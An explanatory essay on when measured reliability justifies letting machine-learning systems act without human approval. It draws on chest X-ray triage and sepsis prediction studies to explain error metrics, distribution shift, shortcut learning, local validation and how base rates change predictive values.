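# When measured reliability justifies letting a machine-learning system act on its own

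## What does a validation study show, and what authority is it used to justify?

Machine-learning systems sort X-rays, steer cars and carry out office tasks by applying patterns extracted from past examples. Before an organisation deploys such a system, somebody usually runs a validation study, which measures the finished system's performance on cases that its developers did not use to build it. The organisation often treats a good result as grounds for giving the system more authority, which means letting it do more without a person approving each decision first. Whether a measured error rate justifies that authority is an open question in medicine, in automated driving and in the use of AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps.

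Chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and in the UK an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) examine a remedy in which software looks at every image and reports the normal ones by itself, while radiologists read the rest. UK rules on medical radiation currently forbid this because they require a human operator to be the final signatory of a report. In Europe, the company Oxipit already holds a CE mark, which indicates regulatory conformity, for a product that does this.

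The evidence for such proposals comes largely from stored images. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises one such study. Louis Lind Plesner, a doctor in Copenhagen, and his colleagues ran a commercial tool on the chest X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, judged each image without seeing the tool's output. The tool flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the images, and the researchers thought a tool could potentially report them safely by itself. They also suggested a larger prospective study in which radiologists would still review the automated reports. In a later RSNA release, on a second Danish study with 1,961 patients, Plesner went further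 and treated measured accuracy as grounds for letting such tools act alone. He said they can rule out disease with great confidence "and thereby provide an autonomous normal report".

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, make the same inference about the whole field. They reviewed eleven studies and concluded that modern systems are ready for clinical practice. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the larger of those was their own.

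### Three degrees of authority

Taking the human "out of the loop" can mean several arrangements, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their main distinction on this in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Under *approval*, the system proposes an action and nothing follows until a person agrees. A mandatory signature counts as approval even if signing has become routine. Under *supervision*, the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop or change the decision before it takes effect. When the system acts *unattended*, nobody is in a position to stop or change the decision in time. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels places approval and a timed veto on neighbouring rungs, as if the difference were small. Yet if the person doesn't respond, the action goes ahead under a timed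 veto and is blocked under approval.

A manager who reads the logs every Friday can improve the system's future decisions but cannot change those already made. Baum and Laux still place that manager "on the loop" because the review can correct the process, even though the system made each individual decision unattended. Authority also applies to a kind of decision more than to a whole machine. In their example, a car requires its driver to confirm a lane change, picks a route that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

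A product's label can overstate how much authority the software has. *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association's code set for medical services, has three levels of "autonomous" software, in wording that the association's panel revised in May 2026. At Level I, a physician must still implement or reject each recommendation, so a product can be called "autonomous" while a doctor decides every case. At Level II, the physician has a reasonable opportunity to negate an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts an action by itself and continues unless a physician steps in, and the physician typically judges the results over several such actions. A system can also have more autonomy than the policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that this happens when approvals are a formality, and it asks for evidence such as how long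 reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

Software already makes some clinical decisions without human review. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) covers a conference presentation by Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London, whose team used software to assess urgent skin-cancer referrals at two hospital sites. Patients whose cases the software classed as benign were discharged without a clinician's review, while a dermatologist assessed high-risk cases remotely. The pathway handled 8,391 patients, and the software alone discharged 31% at one site and 25% at the other. The team found few missed cases and no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up", a qualification that matters for cancers that surface late. A grant from the skincare brand La Roche-Posay partly funded the work.

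### What the numbers measure

Most of the usual performance figures come from one small table. Here are the counts for Plesner's first study, as Vasilev and colleagues list them:

| | Abnormal, per radiologists | Normal, per radiologists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the image | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Tool cleared the image | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 1,090 / 1,100 = 99.1%.
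- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 120 / 429 = 28.0%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 1,090 / 1,399 = 77.9%.
- The error rate is the share of all cases that it gets wrong: (10 + 309) / 1,529 = 20.9%.

The tool was wrong about a fifth of all images, but 309 of its 319 errors were false alarms, and those images go to a radiologist, who would have read them anyway. If the tool has authority only to clear images, only the ten misses count against it. Their rate depends on the denominator, since they are 0.7% of all images, 0.9% of the abnormal ones and 7.7% of the 130 that the tool cleared. Nine of the ten missed images showed subtle findings of little consequence, such as slight wear in the spine or an extra rib. The tenth showed pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, which the hospital's own report had also missed.

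The overall error rate is even less informative when the condition is rare. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated the clearing of 114,229 stored screening mammograms, of which 864 (0.76%) came from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. A program that cleared every image would have an error rate of 0.76% and would miss every cancer. The model they tested, Mirai, gives each image a risk score and clears those below a threshold the user chooses. At a threshold of 0.20, Mirai misclassified 25% of the images but flagged 641 of the 864 cancers. Of the 85,220 images it cleared, 223 came from women with cancer. Radiologists in ordinary practice had recalled 141 of those women for further tests and missed the other 82. At a threshold of 0.05, Mirai cleared 41,127 images, including 49 from women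 with cancer, 30 of whom the radiologists had recalled.

Sensitivity and specificity describe a system at one threshold, and moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other. Nash and colleagues report that specificity falls to between 28% and 67% when researchers tune chest X-ray systems to a sensitivity above 99%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not determine how many errors the system will make in use, because that also depends on the threshold chosen. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, which covers 1,670 images from two Dutch medical centres, one system had an AUROC of 0.918. At a cautious threshold it cleared 314 images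 as normal, 60 of them abnormal by the study's reference standard. At the vendor's recommended threshold it cleared 753, 311 of them abnormal.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system assigns each of a hundred patients a risk of 0.8, about eighty of them have the condition. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it assigns everyone half their true risk.

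### Where the test cases come from

An *internal* validation uses cases from the same source as the development data. One common version is ten-fold cross-validation, in which developers split a dataset into ten parts, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. A *temporal* validation uses later cases from the same site. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes one that used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland and tracked, over two and a half years, four models that predict deaths in hospital.

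An *external* validation tests a system on data from a different site or population than the one it was built on. The mammography simulation is an example because all its test images came from the University of California, San Francisco, and Mirai's developers had used no data from there.

In a *prospective* validation, the investigators settle on the system and the method before the cases arrive. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran one for twelve months at five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service. It was a silent trial, in which the software processed live cases but its output did not affect them. Over 63,083 chest X-rays, the software had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%. A study can be both external and prospective. The San Francisco study was external but retrospective, using images taken between 2006 and 2023.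 Trials that let the output change patients' care go a step further.

### How the cases in use can differ

Every one of these studies samples from some mix of cases, and a little notation makes it easier to say how that mix can change. Let *x* stand for what the system receives, such as an image, and *y* for the right answer, such as "abnormal". P(*x*, *y*) is the probability of meeting that input together with that answer. If *f*(*x*) is the system's output, its error rate is

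r = Σ P(*x*, *y*) · 1[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*]

where the last factor is 1 when the output is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the sum runs over all pairs. The probabilities act as weights. Change the weights and r can change although the system itself has not.

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) = P(*y*) P(*x*|*y*)

The factorization P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) separates how often each input occurs from what the right answer is for that input. P(*y*) P(*x*|*y*) separates how common the condition is from what cases look like with and without it. Guan and colleagues use these factors to define three kinds of distribution shift, and an office spam filter can illustrate all three.

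**Covariate shift** changes P(*x*) but not P(*y*|*x*). For example, the office opens a branch in Madrid and starts to receive a lot of mail in Spanish. Any given message is as likely to be spam as before, but the filter now receives many messages of a kind that was rare in its test data.

**Base-rate shift**, which Guan and colleagues call label shift, changes P(*y*) but not P(*x*|*y*). For example, spammers might get the staff address list, so that junk rises from a tenth of the mail to half but looks the same as before.

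**Concept shift** is a change in P(*y*|*x*), so the same input can have a different correct answer. For example, after the staff subscribe to a supplier's newsletter, a message that used to be junk is one they want.

Nash and colleagues note that radiology has no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. Plesner's team classed any chronic change or anatomical variant as abnormal, so when the tool did not flag an extra rib, they counted it as an error. At a hospital that regards an extra rib as normal, the same output would be correct.

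The three kinds of shift overlap in practice. A younger group of patients is a covariate shift, but if younger people are less often ill, the base rate falls too. A base-rate shift also changes P(*y*|*x*) for ambiguous inputs. For example, a faint shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia during an outbreak. Guan and colleagues keep concept shift separate by defining it as a change in P(*y*|*x*) while P(*x*) stays the same, though they grant that the inputs may also change in practice. Any of the three can exist between two sites from the first day, or develop over time at a single site, which is called drift.

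### From reliability to authority

The step that Plesner made with "thereby" is common outside radiology. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence in the system grew, to see "how we can incrementally release the human". Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, describe a widespread expectation that a model of acceptable quality should be permitted to do more, and they consider it dangerous in healthcare. Written out in full, the reasoning runs as follows:

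1. The system erred at rate r in validation.
2. The cases in use resemble the validation cases.
3. The system and its surroundings stay the same.
4. An error rate of r is acceptable for this degree of authority.

Therefore the organisation may grant the authority.

Premise 1 needs to specify which rate it uses, because 0.7%, 7.7% and 20.9% all describe the same tool on the same images. None of the three shifts affects the premise, because it describes what happened in the study.

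Premise 2 means that P(*x*, *y*) is the same on the first day of use as it was in the study. A covariate shift makes this false by changing the mix of inputs, as when a tool that did well on hospital inpatients is used in a walk-in clinic for young people. A base-rate shift makes it false by changing the proportion of patients who are ill. Concept shift also makes the premise false if the new hospital defines "abnormal" differently. Makers of automated vehicles try to make this premise true by stating in advance the conditions in which the system is designed to work, called its operational design domain.

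Premise 3 extends the claim from the first day to every later day, so any of the three kinds of drift can undermine it. For example, new clinical guidelines can change the right answer for patients whose test results look the same as before. Events that are not distribution shifts, such as a software update, can also undermine the premise. The system's surroundings include the people who work with it, such as a radiologist who used to read every image.

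Premise 4 is a judgement about consequences, and it ties r to a particular degree of authority. If a radiologist has to approve the tool's reports, someone still looks at the image when the tool mistakes pneumonia for a normal result. If the tool reports unattended, the patient goes home with the wrong result.

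## Why does a system that works at one site fail at another?

Premise 2 of that argument, that the cases in use resemble the validation cases, is most doubtful when a system moves to a new site. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how far performance can fall. It scores a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was based on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

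*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's documentation and related studies had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so its correct alerts could seldom have sped up treatment.

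Some of the gap came from a concept shift, a difference in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered it imprecise to identify sepsis from billing codes alone, as Epic had done.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition of sepsis affects the model's measured performance. They trained the model's second version on their own patients and ran it as a silent trial over 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They compared the same scores with three common definitions of sepsis, which gave AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 and case counts ranging from 2,366 to 5,832. That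 spread of 0.09 in AUROC is large, but the shortfall in Michigan was at least 0.13, so the definition alone probably doesn't explain it.

### Patients, equipment and records

Hospitals treat different mixes of patients, and some patients are harder to assess than others. Dutta and colleagues tested how well the model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. Its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Many intensive care patients without sepsis also have failing organs and abnormal test results, which probably makes the true cases harder to identify. A hospital that used the model mainly in intensive care would therefore see worse results than one that used it mainly in the emergency department.

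Measurements can also differ between sites even when the patients are similar. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 216,536 intensive-care stays from three databases, two American and one Swiss. Of 48 measurements, such as heart rate and blood calcium, between 18 and 29 differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum, depending on the pair of databases, even after conversion to common units. With this many stays, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so effect sizes are more informative. Between the Swiss database and either American one, 16 to 18 measurements differed by a medium or large amount, compared with seven between the two American ones. One white-cell measurement ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps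 only because laboratories report it differently.

Gaps in patient records can also make a model less accurate at a new site. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, tested a model on intensive-care databases from Boston and Amsterdam. A copy trained in Amsterdam had an AUROC of 0.89 there and 0.60 in Boston. The copy trained in Boston had scored 0.83 there in its developers' own test, and it scored 0.77 in Amsterdam. Blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. The team scrambled the inputs one at a time to see which ones the model relied on. Laboratory tests that helped at the training hospital were much less useful at the other, and vital signs such as heart rate made up for only part of the loss.

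### Inputs that encode local practice

The first version of the Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order reflects the doctor's opinion as well as the patient's condition. How strongly an order indicates sepsis depends on local prescribing habits. It is weak evidence at a hospital where doctors prescribe at the first hint of fever, but strong evidence at one where they wait for test results. A model trained at the second hospital will raise too many alarms at the first.

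A sepsis model can also look accurate because its predictions follow what staff have already done. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests, when an early warning is most useful. On those data the software did no better than a coin toss.

Epic replaced the model in 2022, and the new version depends less on what doctors have already done. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, repeated their analysis using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for poor blood flow. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues found a larger effect in Massachusetts. Excluding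 predictions made after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under the same definition of sepsis, but excluding those made after the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

Local practice affects the labels used to score a model as well as its inputs. Both teams counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they missed cases that nobody treated. Wong and colleagues add that live alerts may have prompted some of those orders, inflating the model's measured accuracy, although the sepsis rate at their sites did not change noticeably when the new version arrived.

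### Shortcuts and underspecification

A model can also rely on a feature that is unrelated to the illness but happened to accompany it in the training data, which researchers call shortcut learning. The classic medical example is a 2018 paper by John Zech and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Networks could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner. Because the pneumonia rates were so different, ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for detecting pneumonia. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.93 on new images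 from the same two places and 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts. Developers had often taken the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so a network could succeed by recognising the source. They also warned that external validation may not expose a shortcut, because the model will also pass at a new hospital if the data there happen to have the same accidental pattern.

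A good test score does not rule out such rules, because many different rules fit the training data equally well and agree on nearly all the cases in the original site's test set. Which of them a training run produces depends on chance. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described this problem, called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same model many times and changed only the random seed, which sets its starting values. The copies scored almost identically on the ordinary test set, but their scores varied much more on data that differed from it, such as eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set.

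There is a similar pattern in Tranchellini and colleagues' results, although they compared three kinds of neural network rather than three seeds. Trained and tested on one of the American databases, the three networks had AUROCs of 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. On the Swiss patients, they scored 0.647, 0.689 and 0.661. Nobody could have predicted that order from the American results. The Swiss test set contained only 170 stays with sepsis, so some of the spread may be noise.

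### One model, four thresholds

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues is the largest prospective test of the Epic model's second version. It covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all used the first version. The new version was better at every site. The old one, running silently alongside it, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

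| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

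The model ranked patients fairly well everywhere, yet the thresholds varied from 14 to 37. This is possible because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every score at hospital B were half of what hospital A would give the same patient. The order and the AUROC would be unchanged, but a threshold of 28 at A would correspond to 14 at B. If B copied the 28, it would flag only the patients whom A would score at 56 or more, and it would miss many of the cases that A catches.

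If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have lost every alert for patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36, and its sensitivity would have dropped below 60%. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more cases but raised many more false alarms. The scores have no fixed meaning. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60, for example, does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The best threshold also differed between sites for Tan and colleagues' septic-shock model. The copy trained in Amsterdam best balanced sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 0.0125 there and 0.0015 in Boston.

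Every site in the 2026 study tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so the table compares four differently tuned copies. The tuning may have widened the differences between their scores, and it did not put the scores on a common scale. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say how the model performs without tuning.

The researchers suggest that case mix explains part of the variation, since the model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Different sepsis rates also affect how many alerts are false. Another cause was the speed of blood tests. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Michigan's 60% sensitivity thus applies to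 only 70% of its sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, have since run an untuned copy silently over 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the tuned copies. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the sensitivity was 62% and the positive predictive value 14.5%. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62. Dutta and colleagues' locally trained copy reached 0.84 over the same horizon. The two studies differ in patients and methods, so local training may account for only part of the gap.

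### Adapting a model to a new site

Tranchellini and colleagues compared five ways of bringing a sepsis model to a new intensive-care unit. They trained models on one database, moved them to another, and varied how much of the new site's training data was available, from 5% to 100%.

| Strategy | What the new site does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Runs the imported model unchanged | Better than training from scratch only when local data were very scarce |
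| Fine-tuning | Updates only the model's last layers | Consistently poor |
| Retraining | Starts from the imported model and updates all of it | Best with up to 8,000 local stays |
| Local training | Builds a model from its own data alone | Among the best above 32,000 stays |
| Domain adaptation | Trains on both sites' data, with a penalty if the model represents the two differently | Best between 8,000 and 32,000 stays |
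| Pooling | Trains on both sites' data without that penalty | Second-best with few local stays, highest AUROC with many |

Directly imported models had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.69, while models trained on all of a site's own data reached 0.70 to 0.77. Importing still made sense when a site had little data of its own. One kind of network scored 0.57 when trained from scratch on 5% of the Swiss data, about 1,200 stays, but 0.68 or 0.69 when imported from America unchanged.

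Fine-tuning performed poorly, even though it has been the usual method in the research literature. A likely reason is that the earlier layers, which turn raw measurements into patterns, stay fixed. If measurements behave differently at the new hospital, the last layers can only reweight patterns that suited the original hospital. This result is not evidence against the four health systems' fine-tuning of the Epic model, because they updated the parameters of a very different type of model, made of decision trees, on local patients.

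Tranchellini's team used only stored data, and its two main measures do not depend on a threshold, so a hospital that followed the table would still have to find its own threshold.

### Should every site run its own validation?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) think that external validation is given too much weight. Studies of a model's usefulness in practice should follow external validation, but researchers rarely carry them out, so a good result on one or two outside datasets becomes the deciding test. Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals, since conditions change over time. The hospital would start with its historical records, then run the model silently and tune it on the cases it collects.

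Their main argument is that one outside test cannot show how well a product will work everywhere a company sells it. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital organises care. They write that if a program that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. In their longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), they also answer the objection that validation on a similar population should be enough. They argue that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can still have very different workflows and equipment.

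The performance of sepsis models can vary widely between settings. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average. For a hospital about to install a comparable model, the relevant figure is the prediction interval, which estimates where the result in a new setting might fall. It ran from 0.660, which is mediocre, to 0.983, which is nearly perfect.

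Local validation also has weaknesses, starting with the small number of cases at small hospitals. The two smallest in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, and only 19 under the strictest definition. A local test also cannot reveal a shortcut that works locally. If a hospital's portable scanner leaves a mark on the image and its sickest patients get portable scans, a model that relies on the mark will pass every local test until the hospital buys a new scanner. Data from elsewhere can expose such a shortcut, so external validation is worth keeping as a check even if it is no longer the deciding test.

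A different reply to Youssef's team is that performance elsewhere may be fairly predictable. John Miller and colleagues argued this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), after testing large numbers of image classifiers on data like their training set and on data that differed from it, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on suitably rescaled axes, the models fell close to a straight line. Nearly all of them did worse on the new data, but the models that did better on familiar data also did better on the new data. If that held for hospitals, a buyer could choose the model with the best internal results and expect it to remain the best choice.

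A hospital cannot predict the size of the drop from the line alone, because the line's position depends on the new site. The direct way to find that position is to test some models on labelled cases from the site, which is already a form of local validation. Baek and colleagues offered a partial alternative in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). Where the relation holds, they could estimate a network's accuracy on new, unlabelled data from how often pairs of networks agreed.

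But the relation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions, including a tumour-detection dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, where the relation was much weaker. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Damien Teney and colleagues showed cases in which models with better home results did worse elsewhere. This can happen when a shortcut raises accuracy at home and lowers it at the new site. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a benchmark on which the relation holds may be a poor test for shortcuts.

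The sepsis networks in Tranchellini's study do not follow the line well either. The type with the highest internal scores in all three databases came last in three of the four transfers. Three types of network are far too few to refute a trend across hundreds of models, and their internal scores were close together. A hospital choosing between leading products is also likely to find that their internal results are good and close together. Those results can help the hospital discard weak candidates, but it needs its own labelled cases to choose among the rest and set the threshold.

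## What happens to errors when the condition becomes rarer or more common?

Even if a model recognises sick and healthy patients just as well at two hospitals, its flags will be right more often at the one where the condition is more common. Sepsis incidence, for example, ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. A hospital that has chosen a model and set its threshold therefore still has to consider how common the condition is among its own patients.

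Bayes' rule, the theorem that connects P(*x*|*y*) with P(*y*|*x*), gives the size of the change. Let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Of all cases, a share sπ are true cases that the system flags, and a share (1 − c)(1 − π) are non-cases that it flags by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

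The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared cases that really are non-cases:

NPV = c(1 − π) / [c(1 − π) + (1 − s)π]

The remainder, 1 − NPV, is the share of cleared cases in which the system missed the condition. Here is what happens to 10,000 cases at three base rates if the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity 0.95 throughout:

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
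|---|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 90 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Non-cases flagged | 495 | 450 | 400 |
| True cases cleared | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Non-cases cleared | 9,405 | 8,550 | 7,600 |
| Flags that are right (PPV) | 15% | 67% | 82% |
| Misses per 1,000 cleared cases | 1.1 | 11.6 | 25.6 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

At a base rate of 10%, two in three flags are correct. At 1%, a set of 10,000 examples contains only 100 true cases and 9,900 non-cases. The system still flags 5% of the non-cases, so it raises about 495 false alarms, compared with at most 100 correct flags.

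### Acting on flags and clearing the rest

Suppose a hospital wants to let this system order antibiotics for every patient it flags, without a doctor's approval. At a base rate of 10%, a third of the orders would go to patients without the infection, and at 1%, about 85% would. If the hospital instead wants the system to send home the patients it clears, the same fall in the base rate would cut misses from about 12 to about 1 in every 1,000 cleared patients. If the base rate rises from 10% to 20%, as it might in a winter outbreak, flags become more reliable, but misses per 1,000 cleared patients more than double.

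One accuracy figure therefore cannot justify both powers. In the table, accuracy improves slightly as the condition becomes rarer, but the flags go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

The Danish chest X-ray tool described earlier shows how much prevalence matters when a system clears images. In Plesner's first study, 72% of the images were abnormal. The tool cleared 8.5% of all images, and 7.7% of those it cleared were abnormal. At a clinic where only 20% of images were abnormal, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would clear 23% of all images, and 0.8% of those would be abnormal.

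However, a low miss rate among cleared cases can be due to rarity alone, as with the earlier program that clears every mammogram. A patient who has the condition is no safer when it becomes rare, since the system in the table still misses one true case in ten. An organisation that limits misses per cleared case should therefore also set a minimum sensitivity. The total number of errors matters too. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* points out that in tuberculosis testing, for any given sensitivity and specificity, prevalence determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people receive treatment.

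### Enriched test sets

Researchers who study a rare condition often add extra true cases to the validation set, because at a base rate of 1% they would need 10,000 patients to get 100 cases. But the predictive values from such a set apply only to its artificial mix. If half the patients in the set have the condition, the system in the table has a PPV of 95%, compared with 15% in a population where 1% have it. The added cases also make clearing patients look more dangerous than it is, with 95 misses per 1,000 cleared patients in the validation set and about one per 1,000 in the population.

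A reader can put a study's sensitivity and specificity into Bayes' rule with the local base rate and get the right answer if enrichment changed only the proportion of true cases, but it often changes the kind of case as well. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' datasets may contain more cases with obvious signs of disease than would occur in a screening programme, which can inflate the reported performance.

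*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have such an infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In that study, 96% of positive results would be right. Adjusting for the doctor's base rate of 10% lowers this to 78%. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make only 50% of the doctor's positive results right. Adjusting the first study's figure for the base rate therefore removed less than half of the overstatement.

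### When the severity of cases changes

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over easy and hard cases, so they change when the mix of cases changes. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this in 1978, and it is now known as the spectrum effect. It matters a good deal for machine learning, but doctors usually learn that sensitivity and specificity are properties of the test and do not depend on the base rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating both as stable "for all intents and purposes" and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic.

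A test's sensitivity and specificity can change even when the base rate does not, because many diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, is defined by a cut-off in blood glucose, and any measurement has some error. A patient whose true level is just above the cut-off may easily test below it, while one far above it almost never will. The more people a population has near the cut-off, the more mistakes the test makes. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations, both with a base rate of 20%. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% where many people were near the cut-off, compared with 98% and 99% where the sick and the healthy were further apart. By Bayes' rule, 38 of every 1,000 people who tested negative in the first population would have the disease, compared with 5 in the second.

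Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, which tested commercial chest X-ray software at the University of Tokyo Hospital. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The patients were lying on their backs, which makes it harder to see, so the researchers used CT scans to establish who had one. They counted each side of the chest separately, giving 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without. The software's sensitivity was 61.0% overall, 97.4% for air pockets more than 35 mm across and 44.9% for smaller ones. Its overall specificity was 94.3%.

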